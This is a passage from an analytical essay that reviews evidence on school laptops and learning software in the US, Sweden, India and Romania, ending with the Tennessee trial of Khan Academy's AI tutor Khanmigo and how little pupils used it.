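It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the laptops. Mooresville also retrained its teachers, and many of them began assigning video lectures as homework and using class time for exercises. Its superintendent told Genota that a change in how the district taught had done more than the devices. "It's hard to tell exactly why" the program worked, Hull said. Another district that bought the same laptops could therefore see a much smaller improvement.

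Because Mooresville was the only district in the program, the estimated effect includes anything else that happened there after 2008. Poverty, for example, rose faster in the neighbouring counties during the recession. Hull and Duch adjusted for this using eligibility for free and reduced-price lunches, which is a crude measure of a family's finances. With only one district in the program, the usual formulas also tend to give margins of error that are too narrow.

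Some of Hull and Duch's checks supported their result less well. When they followed the same pupils over time, the gain grew to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but in that analysis Mooresville's pupils were already improving faster before the laptops came, so the parallel trends assumption probably fails. When they adjusted for each pupil's score the year before, the estimates were slightly negative measured against 2008 and positive, at about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, measured against 2007. Hull and Duch give these estimates little weight because last year's score already includes any benefit from last year's laptop. That is a reasonable objection, but the result would be firmer if it depended less on the choice of starting year.

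### Sweden

Swedish schools adopted one-to-one programs at different times, so researchers could study many rollouts. *Hur påverkas studieprestationer i skolan av en dator per elev?* ("How does one computer per pupil affect school performance?"), by Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark (2019), links a survey of schools in 26 municipalities to national records for about 50,000 pupils in grades 7 to 9. All the pupils started seventh grade in a school without a program, and about 15 percent, or some 7,500, were at a school that introduced one before they left. The researchers compared the change in results at those schools with the change at schools that did not introduce a program.

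Research in Sweden found no average effect on ninth-grade national tests in Swedish, English or maths, or on going on to upper secondary school. Among pupils whose parents had less education, maths results were slightly worse and fewer started an academic course at 16. Tablets also appeared to lead to worse results in Swedish than laptops did.

The Swedish study is better evidence than Mooresville's about the effect on an average pupil, because a coincidence in one town cannot produce its result. Schools still chose when to adopt, and early adopters' scores might have followed a different trend even without laptops. The study also covers only the first two or three years of each program, because every pupil began seventh grade without a program and left after ninth. If schools need four years to learn to use laptops well, as Mooresville's scores might suggest, the study would have missed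 most of the benefit.

The comparison schools also had computers, but fewer of them. Hall and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Sweden's education agency that compared how often pupils used them. In Swedish, 66 percent of pupils at one-to-one schools used a device in most lessons, compared with 28 percent elsewhere. In maths, the figures were 25 and 11 percent. If using a device in most maths lessons raised a pupil's score by 0.20 SD and the programs had no other effect, the 14-percentage-point difference in use would raise the average score by only about 0.03 SD (0.14 × 0.20), which researchers could easily miss.

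Hall and Lundin (2023), in *Teaching, technology and test scores*, repeated the study with sixth graders and again found no important average effect, but pupils with highly educated parents did better in Swedish and English. The subgroup gains were 0.01 to 0.03 SD per semester. Hall and Lundin call these gains small, though they would total 0.06 to 0.18 SD if they accumulated over six semesters.

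Both Swedish studies therefore suggest that laptops do relatively more for children from educated families. In Mooresville, too, Hull and Duch found no maths gain among the poorest pupils, those who qualified for free lunches. But pupils just above that income line, who got reduced-price lunches, gained more than average. Apart from the technology skills measured in Texas, there is little evidence here that giving every child a laptop narrows the gap between rich and poor.

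### Ten studies out of 96

Researchers usually make sense of mixed results with a meta-analysis, which averages the effects from many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 65 journal articles and 31 doctoral dissertations written between 2001 and 2015, but included only ten studies in its meta-analysis of achievement. The average effects were positive in English, writing, maths and science, and Education Week (2016) gives the overall effect as 0.16 SD. Zheng said that was noticeably less than the effect of smaller classes or individual tutoring, and that much of the other research consisted of case studies in a handful of schools.

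An average of 0.16 SD is good evidence that pupils in the programs studied tended to do better than the pupils they were compared with, but it doesn't show that the laptops were the reason. If ambitious schools are more likely to adopt laptops, most of the ten studies will be biased in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the bias. A few years later, Hall and colleagues reviewed the international research and singled out two studies as having the most credible methods, one from Uruguay and the early study from Peru. Neither found an effect on language or maths scores.

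The average is also a poor guide to what the next district should expect. If the true effects of different programs were normally distributed around 0.16 SD with a standard deviation of 0.15, about one program in seven would lower scores. Ten studies are too few to measure that spread well, let alone to identify which features of a program produce good results. In Michigan, evaluators compared eight matched pairs of schools. The laptop school did better in four pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and chance alone would often produce a split about that even.

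People running the programs were more confident. ASCD cites a 2008 survey of 364 leaders of large districts with one-to-one programs, in which 78 percent believed the laptops were having at least a moderate effect on achievement, including 33 percent who believed the effect was significant. ASCD says most large evaluations at the time had found mixed results or none.

These leaders had chosen or inherited the programs, and few people in that position like to report that the spending had no effect. But Mooresville's experience suggests that many could have been sincere and still wrong. Its leaders watched proficiency rise by 20 points after the laptops arrived, but from inside the district they could not see that scores in neighbouring districts were rising too. If one of the neighbouring counties had bought laptops in 2008, its superintendent would have had an impressive chart to show the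 school board, even if the laptops had made no difference.

### The 2026 campaign against classroom screens

Now that opinion has turned against school devices, people could make the same mistake in the other direction. Ma (2026), in *Classroom devices deprive kids of skills needed in the AI future*, reports that by July lawmakers in at least 17 US states had introduced or debated bills on devices or screens in classrooms. Los Angeles, which once planned to give every pupil an iPad, has banned screens in school for children up to first grade. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist, told a Senate committee that Gen Z is the first generation in modern history to score lower than the one before it on standardised tests. He cited a strong correlation between scores and time spent on computers at school.

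Piper (2026), in *Why schools keep losing the technology bet*, notes that 88 percent of US public schools now say they have a one-to-one program, yet American pupils are worse at reading and maths than they were in 2015 and no better than in 2005. A very large benefit from laptops would be hard to miss in those figures, so anyone who promised that they would transform American education was wrong.

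The national decline in scores does not show that the devices caused it. Nearly every school was using more technology over the same years, so there is no comparison group, just as there was none in Maine. Many other things also changed, including how much time children spend on phones outside school. The pandemic's effect is the hardest to separate out. It closed schools and made computers essential to teaching at the same time, so scores would have fallen and screen use would have risen even if the screens had done no damage.

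Piper also quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2015 found "no appreciable improvements in student achievement" in countries that had invested heavily in classroom technology. The evidence came from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Taken at face value, the finding shows a lack of gains, not harm. It is also weak evidence about cause, because countries do not buy computers at random. A government may buy them because its students' scores are falling, and a comparison of countries would then make computers look useless or harmful even if they had helped.

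Comparing pupils within a country has a similar problem. The OECD found that pupils who used computers moderately at school did somewhat better than those who rarely used them, while very heavy users did much worse. Heavy use may well distract pupils, but schools also put struggling pupils on remedial software, in which case low scores lead to more computer use.

Studies that compare schools with and without programs in the same years provide better evidence on harm, and they give the campaign only limited support. They found no fall in average maths or reading scores in Texas or Mooresville, and the average effect in Sweden was close to zero, so handing out laptops is unlikely to have done large damage to the typical pupil in those places. The signs of harm among Swedish pupils with less educated parents deserve to be taken seriously, as does the drop in reading for pleasure in Mooresville,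 of about five minutes a day. But the studies cover only school years from 2004 to 2016. Children now start on devices younger and spend more of the school day on them, so a study of seventh graders who got their first school laptop in 2012 is weak evidence about a six-year-old who uses a tablet for most lessons.

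## India and Romania: what computer time replaced

A pupil who spends an hour on a computer gives up an hour of something else, such as a maths lesson, homework or play. The programs in Peru, the United States and Sweden changed so many parts of the day at once that researchers could rarely tell what pupils had given up. Studies from India and Romania give clearer evidence of what the computers replaced. Together they show that whether a technology works depends on what it replaces and who supports it.

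### Gujarat: the same software during and after school

Gyan Shala, a nonprofit in the Indian state of Gujarat, teaches poor children in first to third grade. Its teachers are local women who would not qualify to teach in a government school, but they follow a script for each 15-minute block of the three-hour school day. On one test, its third graders outscored fourth graders from a nearby city's public schools in almost every part of maths and language.

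In 2004 Gyan Shala began trying out maths software on old, donated computers. Each screen showed two sets of exercises side by side, so one child could work with the keyboard and another with the mouse. The exercises roughly matched the day's lesson and did not adapt to the child.

*Complement or Substitute?* (Linden 2008) reports two randomised trials of this software. In the first, which covered 23 schools, Gyan Shala had planned for pupils to use the computers outside school hours, but its local managers scheduled them during the school day. For the second half of the year, pupils in the 11 schools chosen by lottery spent about a third of each school day on the computers instead of in their usual lessons. They ended up 0.57 SD behind the comparison schools in maths. A second trial a year later covered 37 schools in other parts of Gujarat. Pupils with computers used them before or after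 school, missed no lessons, and finished 0.28 SD ahead. The average across both trials was close to zero, so an evaluator who saw only that figure would have concluded that the software did nothing.

The software could have been equally good in both trials. Suppose that an hour a day on it raises maths scores by 0.2 SD over a year, that an hour a day of Gyan Shala's teaching raises them by 0.5 SD, and that children learn no maths in an hour of free time:

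added after school: 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 SD

replacing a lesson: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 SD

The comparison pupils had ordinary Gyan Shala lessons in both trials. In the first trial, the computer users missed an hour of those lessons a day.

Lost teaching time alone seems unlikely to explain such a large loss. By Kraft's arithmetic, an American second grader gains a little over 0.5 SD in maths in half a school year. Losing a third of the lessons would then reduce that gain by about 0.2 SD, even if the children learned nothing from the computers. Indian children may learn at a different pace, and Gyan Shala's own exams, which followed its curriculum closely, could have magnified the difference. The computers may also have disrupted the rest of the day. Linden's margin of error includes a loss of only 0.04 SD.

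The after-school gain is uncertain too. It is statistically significant under one of Linden's two methods but not under the more cautious one, and it came mainly from third graders and the weakest third of pupils. The two trials took place in different years and districts, and the second lasted about twice as long. These differences may explain some of the gap between the two results, because schools were randomly chosen to get computers within each trial but were not randomly assigned to one version or the other.

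### Delhi: teaching at the pupil's own level

Gyan Shala's software gave everyone in a class much the same work. This doesn't suit many Indian classrooms, where pupils in the same grade can be years apart in what they have learned. In Delhi, researchers tested Mindspark, a program that adapts to each pupil.

*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial in India with 619 pupils, nearly all in grades 6 to 9, from five public schools in poor neighbourhoods. A lottery gave 314 of them free places at after-school centres that normally charged about $3 a month. The centres ran 90-minute sessions six days a week, with half of each session spent on the software and half in a group of about 15 with an instructor. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than losers. Both effects are large on Kraft's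 scale, and they are effects of being offered a place, as winners attended only 58 percent of sessions on average.

In their working paper, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017) used the software's diagnostic test to show how badly ordinary lessons fitted these pupils. The average sixth grader was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth grader about four and a half. Pupils in the same grade worked at levels spanning five or six grades. The weakest third of the comparison group made no measurable progress during the study, even though they were enrolled in school throughout.

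Mindspark started each pupil at the level the diagnostic test indicated, then chose later exercises according to how the pupil did. A ninth grader could spend the session on fifth-grade fractions. The software also used millions of earlier answers to identify common mistakes. For example, a pupil who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.7 because 35 is larger than 7 needs different help from one who cannot yet read decimals.

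Most of the maths exercises were below grade level, so most of the gains were too. Lottery winners did no better than losers on grade-level maths questions, and their scores on the school's own maths exam did not rise significantly. A head teacher who looked only at that exam would have concluded that the program had failed in maths. The researchers' own test also included easier questions, and they gave it on paper so that pupils used to computers would have no advantage.

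### Software, extra hours and staff

In the Delhi trial, winners got the software, an instructor and up to nine more hours of study a week, while losers got none of these. De Barros (2023) points out that education technology usually changes study time, teaching and software together, which makes it hard to isolate the technology's own effect.

Extra hours and an adult were probably not enough to produce Mindspark's gains. Muralidharan and colleagues' best evidence for this is another trial, which Berry and Mukherjee ran in Delhi at about the same time. It offered pupils of similar age two hours of after-school tutoring, six days a week, in groups of up to 20, and test scores had not improved after a full year. Mindspark's group sessions also sometimes put first graders and ninth graders in the same room, so the instructor could hardly have taught them all much maths.

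But the tutors in the other trial taught the grade-level curriculum, which was far too hard for most of these pupils, so the two programs differed in teaching level as well as technology. A tutor who taught each child fifth-grade fractions without a computer might have done as well, though probably at a higher cost. There is good evidence that Mindspark's approach worked, but weaker evidence that it needed software. The instructors also mattered, because they got pupils to attend and kept them working.

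All three centres closed soon after the study because parents would not pay even the subsidised fee. The developers then adapted Mindspark for the school day, where it would have to replace lessons, the role in which the Gujarat software had done so badly. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested this version in 80 public schools in Rajasthan, half of which were chosen by lottery to get the program. It replaced between a quarter and a half of maths and Hindi lessons. After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. These gains were smaller than those in Delhi, but pupils spent no extra time at school.

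Replacing lessons with Mindspark did not hurt pupils in Rajasthan, which complicates a popular reading of the earlier trials. *Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) attributes the reversal in Gujarat to "a single design choice", whether the software replaced teaching or supplemented it, and applies the same test to AI. Pupils in Rajasthan probably learned less from the lessons they missed, because the average eighth grader there worked at a fourth-grade level in maths while teachers mostly followed the eighth-grade textbook. Mindspark also adapted to the pupil, unlike the Gujarat software. No trial separates these two explanations, but either way a school needs to know how much its pupils learn from the lessons it plans to give up.

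Each Rajasthan school also had a local assistant who kept the computer lab running. In the third year, the program cut costs by sharing one assistant among three or four schools. Pupils then spent less time on Mindspark and gained less, though they seemed to learn about as much per hour of use as before. The change was not randomized, so other differences between the years may have contributed.

### Uttar Pradesh: the same software with and without support

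A later experiment directly tested how much staff matter. In 2022 a group of government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, began using Khan Academy's free maths exercises and videos, without an AI tutor. The schools had tablets, and Khan Academy trained the teachers, ran a helpline and gave awards to the best schools. Even so, only 44 percent of registered pupils opened the program during the 2023–24 school year. Internet connections failed, registering pupils was tedious, and many teachers saw no reason to make time for the program.

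*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) covers 83 of these schools in the following year. All of them kept Khan Academy, and 28, chosen by lottery, also got a "lab-in-charge", a part-time supervisor whose only job was to make sure pupils used it. The supervisors held two sessions a week for each class during school hours. They reported broken connections, stopped pupils from playing games and chose exercises to match what a class had just covered. For about six weeks, they also had pupils go back over material they had missed.

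The supervisors raised use from about 7 minutes a week to between 40 and 47, depending on which schools the researchers counted. After 31 weeks, pupils in the supervised schools were well ahead in maths, but by how much also depends on the sample:

| | Fuller sample | Restricted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 80 | 74 |
| Pupils | 7,888 | 5,535 |
| Weekly use with a supervisor | 39.6 minutes | 47.4 minutes |
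| Weekly use without one | 7.1 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Effect of the offer in maths | 0.33 SD | 0.44 SD |

The researchers highlight the higher figure, which they describe as almost half a standard deviation. That figure excludes six schools where they suspected cheating on the first test. Four of the six had supervisors, and all four later dropped out of the program, mostly for lack of devices, internet access or support. Excluding them removes most of the program's failures, so 0.33 SD better estimates what a government would gain by offering supervisors to every school. That is still a large effect, and the program cost about $14 per pupil over seven months.

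The result has other weaknesses. About 45 percent of the pupils thought to be enrolled did not take the final test. The share was similar in both groups of schools, but nobody knows how the missing pupils would have done. One of the three researchers works for Khan Academy, although an independent agency wrote the tests and outside staff supervised them. Boarding schools have their pupils on site all day, which probably makes regular sessions easier to organise than at day schools.

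Because every school had the same software, the trial isolates the effect of support much better than the Delhi study could. But that support included more than better-run lessons. Pupils in the restricted sample practised maths for an extra 37 minutes a week, and about 15 of those minutes came outside school hours or during holidays, when practice did not replace a lesson. Supervisors also gave medals and earphones to pupils who practised regularly.

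The trial supports the claim that these schools got little from Khan Academy until someone was responsible for its use. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude more broadly that the main constraint on this kind of software "is not technology or content", but the trial did not compare Khan Academy with better or worse software. No school got a supervisor with paper exercises either, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain depended on the tablets.

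### Romania: computers at home

Children at home usually have no timetable or lab assistant, so they decide for themselves what to give up for the computer. Economists call this displacement, when time spent on one activity reduces the time spent on another. A Romanian program shows how harmful it can be.

From 2004 the Romanian government gave poor families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a home computer. In 2008 about 52,000 eligible families applied, but there was money for only 35,484 vouchers. The government gave them to the families with the lowest monthly income per person first, and they ran out at an income of 62.58 lei (about $27) per person.

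*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) used the voucher's income cut-off to estimate its effects. Malamud and Pop-Eleches surveyed more than 3,000 of the families a year later and estimated how children's results varied with income on each side of the cut-off. If grades change smoothly with income but jump at 62.58 lei, the voucher probably caused the jump. Their preferred estimates use families within 30 lei of the cut-off. A narrower band would make the families more alike but leave fewer of them to compare.

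Families could not easily have adjusted their reported income to qualify, because nobody knew the cut-off until after applications were in. Malamud and Pop-Eleches also found no suspicious cluster of families just below it.

Winning a voucher raised the chance of owning a computer by about 50 percentage points. Children in the winning families scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a test of computer skills, but had lower school grades in maths, Romanian and English by about the same amount. They also did better on Raven's matrices, the pattern test from the Peruvian studies, though that gain was smaller among families very close to the cut-off.

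The children spent about three more hours a week on a computer, mostly playing games. They read less for pleasure and watched less television, and there was weaker evidence that they did less homework. The education ministry had offered 530 free multimedia lessons to go with the computers, but only about 9 percent of the families surveyed had any educational software installed, while 65 percent had games.

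Grades fell in Romania, whereas free laptops at home did not change test scores in the Lima experiments. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Teachers' grades can reflect missing homework as well as what a child knows, and Malamud and Pop-Eleches had no separate test of maths or reading. The Romanian result is therefore strong evidence that the computers hurt children's schoolwork and somewhat weaker evidence that the children learned less.

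Parents may have been able to limit the fall in grades. In families with rules about homework, grades fell about half as much, and children still gained the computer skills. Rules about computer use reduced the gain in skills without protecting grades. Parents who set rules probably differ from other parents in many ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive, but they fit the Indian evidence that results depend on what the adults around the computer do.

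Without the cut-off, the study could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Among families who did not win a voucher, children with a computer at home had higher grades than children without one. Families who bought their own computers probably had children who were already doing better at school, but a simple survey would have made the computers look like the cause.

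## Tennessee: two years with the AI tutor Khanmigo

The pupils in Uttar Pradesh used Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which launched in 2023. Khanmigo gives students hints and asks questions about the problem on the screen instead of giving them the answer. In a TED talk that year, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted that AI would give every student on the planet a personal tutor. By April 2026 he was calling Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students because they "just didn't use it much", according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

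A trial in Tennessee, published four months later, recorded how much pupils used the tutor as well as how much maths they learned.

### The trial

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports an experiment in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County over two school years, 2024–25 and 2025–26. Pupils there who are behind in maths already attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued their usual sessions. The experiment covered 53 grade groups, 28 with the program and 25 without.

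The software assigned each pupil exercises based on their latest score on MAP, a standard test that the district gives every term. Pupils could open Khanmigo with one click throughout. They attended 94 percent of their remedial sessions whether or not they had Khan Academy, so the program replaced other remedial work rather than adding to it. In this respect the trial is closer to the one in Rajasthan than to the one in Delhi's after-school centres.

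The comparison was demanding because many pupils in the other grades used practice software such as Waggle, IXL or Zearn, though some had small-group teaching or worksheets. Four of the 18 schools used only software in their remedial sessions, four used none and ten used a mixture. The comparison therefore closely matches the choice facing a district that is considering switching its own remedial sessions to Khan Academy.

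The trial is much less useful for judging the AI alone, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos (2024), in the trial registration *AI-Powered Tutoring*, planned to give every pupil in the program the tutor "to maximize power", meaning the chance of detecting an effect of the whole package. Splitting the program grades into groups with and without Khanmigo would have made each comparison less precise, and the registered design was already expected to miss most effects much smaller than 0.17 SD.

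### Test scores

Pupils in the program gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than pupils in the comparison grades. Over a school year, the effect of the offer was about 0.06 SD, which is barely medium on Kraft's scale. These are the yearly estimates, with approximate 95 percent intervals:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD |
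| 95 percent interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Average share of terms spent in remedial maths | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of full participation | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.09 SD |

The last two rows are included because many pupils improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis. Dropping them would have removed many of the program's successes. But pupils who had left no longer used Khan Academy in the sessions, and by the last term they made up 40 percent of the sample. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share of time pupils spent in remedial maths gives an estimate for a pupil who took part all year.

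The difference in effects between the two years is well within what chance could produce, although the second year looks better and pupils practised more in it, an average of 10.8 hours compared with 5.7 in the first.

The result also depends on adjusting for pupils' earlier scores. Pupils in the program began the average term about 0.04 SD behind the comparison pupils and ended it almost level with them, so anyone in the district who compared only the end-of-term averages would have concluded that the program did nothing. Adjusting for earlier scores is standard practice and makes the estimate far more precise, so it is no reason to dismiss the gain.

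There are two other reasons for caution. First, MAP scores determined which exercises pupils got, so the practice may have suited the MAP test unusually well. Tennessee's state test has no such link to Khan Academy, and the researchers had registered it as an equally important outcome, but its results were not ready when they published. Second, the analysis plan on the registry dates from 14 May 2026, six days after the last round of testing ended, so it gives less protection against choosing a method that produces a favourable result than a plan posted before the trial would have.

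The licence cost only about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil, so Khan Academy produces a much larger gain per dollar. However, a school can't multiply that gain by buying more licences for a struggling pupil. The $15 also excludes the cost of the staff who ran the sessions, whom the district was already paying, and of any help from the research team. The registered plan included teacher training, a project manager and regular coaching.

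### Practice or the tutor?

Oreopoulos and Low give most of the credit to structured practice at the right level, mainly because Khan Academy seems to have produced similar gains before it had an AI tutor. The evidence comes from *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026), which used data on more than 200,000 pupils. It estimated that a class gained 0.031 SD from 6.6 hours of practice a year, or about 11 minutes a week, and projected a gain of 0.085 SD for 30 minutes a week. Pupils in the Tennessee program averaged 30 minutes a week and gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD, which looks very close to that projection.

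It is a looser match in hours. The projection assumes 30 minutes a week all year, or about 18 hours, and the Tennessee pupils averaged only 10.8 hours even in the second year. At the benchmark rate of 0.0047 SD per hour, that should have produced:

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

The actual effect that year was 0.08 SD. The extra 0.03 SD could have come from Khanmigo. It could also have come from well-supervised sessions, which is Oreopoulos and Low's explanation, since the benchmark study found gains of up to 0.0086 SD per hour in classes that were good at turning practice into mastered skills. Or it could be chance, because the margin of error on the 0.08 SD estimate is about ±0.08 SD.

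The benchmark is also a quasi-experiment. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that the researchers looked at how scores changed when a teacher's classes used Khan Academy more in one year than in another. For each pupil, they used the average practice time of the rest of the class, so that a keen pupil's extra hours would not distort the result. This still assumes that teachers did not otherwise improve their maths lessons in the years when they used the software more. Changes in maths practice were not associated with changes in reading scores, which makes a general improvement in teaching less likely, but this check might have missed the effect of a new maths textbook. Two of the five authors, including Yamkovenko, work for Khan Academy. A third sits on its research advisory board, according to Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online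 math practice can improve skills* (2026).

Two differences between the studies make the match between their results harder to interpret. Eames and colleagues studied pupils at every level and found that weaker pupils gained less per hour, while everyone in the Tennessee trial was behind. Many of the Tennessee comparison pupils were also using similar software. Both differences would lead us to expect smaller gains per hour in Tennessee, so the tutor may have contributed a little more than the researchers' comparison suggests.

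The researchers' other evidence comes from comparing pupils within the program. Each extra skill mastered per week was associated with end-of-term scores 0.015 SD higher. Conversations with Khanmigo had a weaker link to scores, which vanished once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. But Khanmigo presumably helps, if at all, by helping pupils master skills, so controlling for those skills would hide the benefit. Pupils may also write to a tutor more when they are struggling, which could weaken the link.

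Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it", but that they cannot rule out some contribution from the tutor. Barshay (2026) goes further in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reporting that the tutor "didn't add anything". That may be true, but the trial cannot establish it because every pupil in the program had Khanmigo.

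### What pupils wrote to Khanmigo

The strongest reason to doubt that the tutor had much effect is that pupils used it so little. For the second year, the researchers matched Khanmigo messages to exercise records for 563 pupils. Of these, 96 percent messaged the tutor at least once, counting clicks on suggested questions as messages. The median pupil did so on a third of the days they practised. A tutor should be most useful when pupils make mistakes, which they did in more than half of all exercise sessions, but the median pupil sent a message in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made one.

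Most messages were short:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

One pupil explained why an angle had to be 60 degrees by ruling out the other choices. Another asked Khanmigo for an essay on the history of pizza. Of the 94,485 messages, 14.5 percent were mathematical questions or steps of reasoning. That is about 24 per pupil over the year, though heavy users sent a disproportionate share of them.

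The 14.5 percent probably understates how many messages were part of real work. If Khanmigo asks a pupil for the sides of a rectangle, "10, 6" is a good reply, but it counts as a bare answer. Oreopoulos and Low say they cannot tell from their data which pupils were thinking and which were typing numbers to get through the exercise. The figures on how often pupils wrote at all do not depend on this classification, and they are low enough on their own to show that pupils made little use of the tutor.

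Low use limits what the trial can say about the tutor's quality. Suppose that consulting Khanmigo after every mistake would raise a pupil's scores by 0.20 SD over a year, and that the benefit is proportional to use. A pupil who consulted it after 17 percent of mistakes would gain:

0.17 × 0.20 ≈ 0.03 SD

An effect that small would fall within the trial's margin of error, so the data fit both a useless tutor and a good one that pupils mostly ignored. The difference matters little to a school deciding what to buy, but a developer would need to make very different changes in each case.

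Pupils had few practical obstacles to using the tutor. It was free to them, they were already sitting in front of it, and an adult was in the room. Khan compares Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a class and waits for students to come over, which most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says students are not very good at asking questions. A geometry teacher in Indiana told Chalkbeat that her students found Khanmigo frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. Withholding answers has a good educational purpose, but it also removes many pupils' main reason for opening a chatbot.

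### Sal Khan's figure of 0.14 SD

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan accepts that pupils rarely used the tutor. But he argues that the estimates of 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the program's effect, and that readers should "anchor on" 0.14 SD.

Khan has a reasonable case for looking beyond the effect of the offer. Low take-up usually means that people ignored a product, and a buyer should count that against it. In Tennessee, though, take-up was low largely because pupils caught up and left the remedial sessions. A district could give licences only to pupils still in those sessions, and would then want to know what a year in the program does for them. Khan is also right that other practice software made for a tougher comparison than a study hall with no software would have.

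But Khan misdescribes the number. He writes that the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" in the sessions for the whole second year and found that they gained 0.14 SD over the comparison group. The researchers got 0.14 by dividing the effect on everyone, 0.084 SD, by a participation rate of about 0.6. This assumes that pupils got nothing from the program in the terms after they left. If some of them kept benefiting from what they had learned, 0.14 is too high, which is why Oreopoulos and Low call the same calculation for single terms an upper bound.

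The researchers also tried something close to what Khan describes, limiting the comparison to pupils still in remedial maths that term. The effect was 0.039 SD per term, almost identical to the 0.040 SD for the full sample. This comparison is probably biased against the program, because pupils still in the sessions had weaker starting scores in the program grades than in the comparison grades. That likely bias explains why the researchers preferred to rescale, but it gives no independent support for 0.14.

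The figure also comes from the better of the two years. Across both years, the implied effect of full participation is 0.09 SD. Khan attributes the weak first year to late enrolment and a change of testing system. That is plausible, but other districts could have similar problems in their first year. Rescaling also widens the margin of error. The second-year interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.16 SD for the offer becomes about 0.01 to 0.28 SD for participants, before accounting for rounding, so the data are consistent with either a trivial or a large benefit.

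The 0.14 SD and 0.06 SD figures both describe Khan Academy and Khanmigo together. A district that already has Khan Academy can learn very little from either figure about whether to add the tutor.

### Opening the tutor by default

For most of the trial, pupils had to click to open Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026, shortly before the final term of sessions, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of exercise sessions in which pupils sent a message, in that share among sessions with a mistake, or in the length of conversations. This suggests that having to click was not what had kept pupils from writing more.

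The change reached all the program pupils at once, so this was a before-and-after comparison. Interest in the tutor may have been fading, and the open window could have kept use from falling. The records do suggest that pupils were relying on the tutor less. Among those still in the sessions, practice rose from 42 minutes a week in the autumn to 48 in the spring, while conversations stayed at about 2.6 a week.

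The test scores are not good evidence that the new design helped. Effects in the trial's five terms differ by no more than chance would produce, and a chat window is unlikely to have raised scores if pupils wrote no more in it than before. But the effect was largest in the term after the switch, at 0.07 SD, so a company could easily mislead people by crediting the new design.

Even when the Khanmigo window is open, the pupil has to type first. In the version that Khan Academy released to all its partner districts after the trial, Khanmigo appears when a pupil gets a problem wrong and offers to work through it, according to Barshay. Khan also plans to let a corrected answer count towards finishing an exercise if the pupil worked on it with the tutor. The Tennessee results do not cover this version and may underestimate how well it works.

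A little evidence supports the new approach. Oreopoulos, Low and two other researchers built their own maths program for a short experiment in the same district, with a tutor that appeared without pupils asking for it. Chalkbeat reports that pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better than the comparison group on a quiz without AI a week later. Oreopoulos and Low describe that last gain as small and imprecise, but it is a gain in unassisted performance, which an increase in chatting would not demonstrate.

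### An AI reading tutor and human encouragement

Younger children used a different AI tutor even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials of the tutor, a reading platform, one with 174 pupils in after-school programs and the other with 181 pupils during the school day. All the children had the platform and were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week. Some, chosen at random, also got a human helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were program staff in one district and strong readers from middle school in the other.

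In the after-school programs, children without a helper averaged 2.2 minutes a week, and about 39 percent never used the platform. In the schools, they averaged 5.2 minutes, and about 47 percent never used it. Helpers added one minute a week in the after-school programs and 4.4 minutes in the schools. The number of stories children read rose by 71 and 80 percent, respectively, but the after-school children had been reading only about one story a month.

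Reading scores did not improve in either district. The helpers added only about 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 in the other over the whole study, so a measurable gain would have been surprising. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The trials also compared children who all had the AI tutor, so they tested the effect of the helpers, not the AI.

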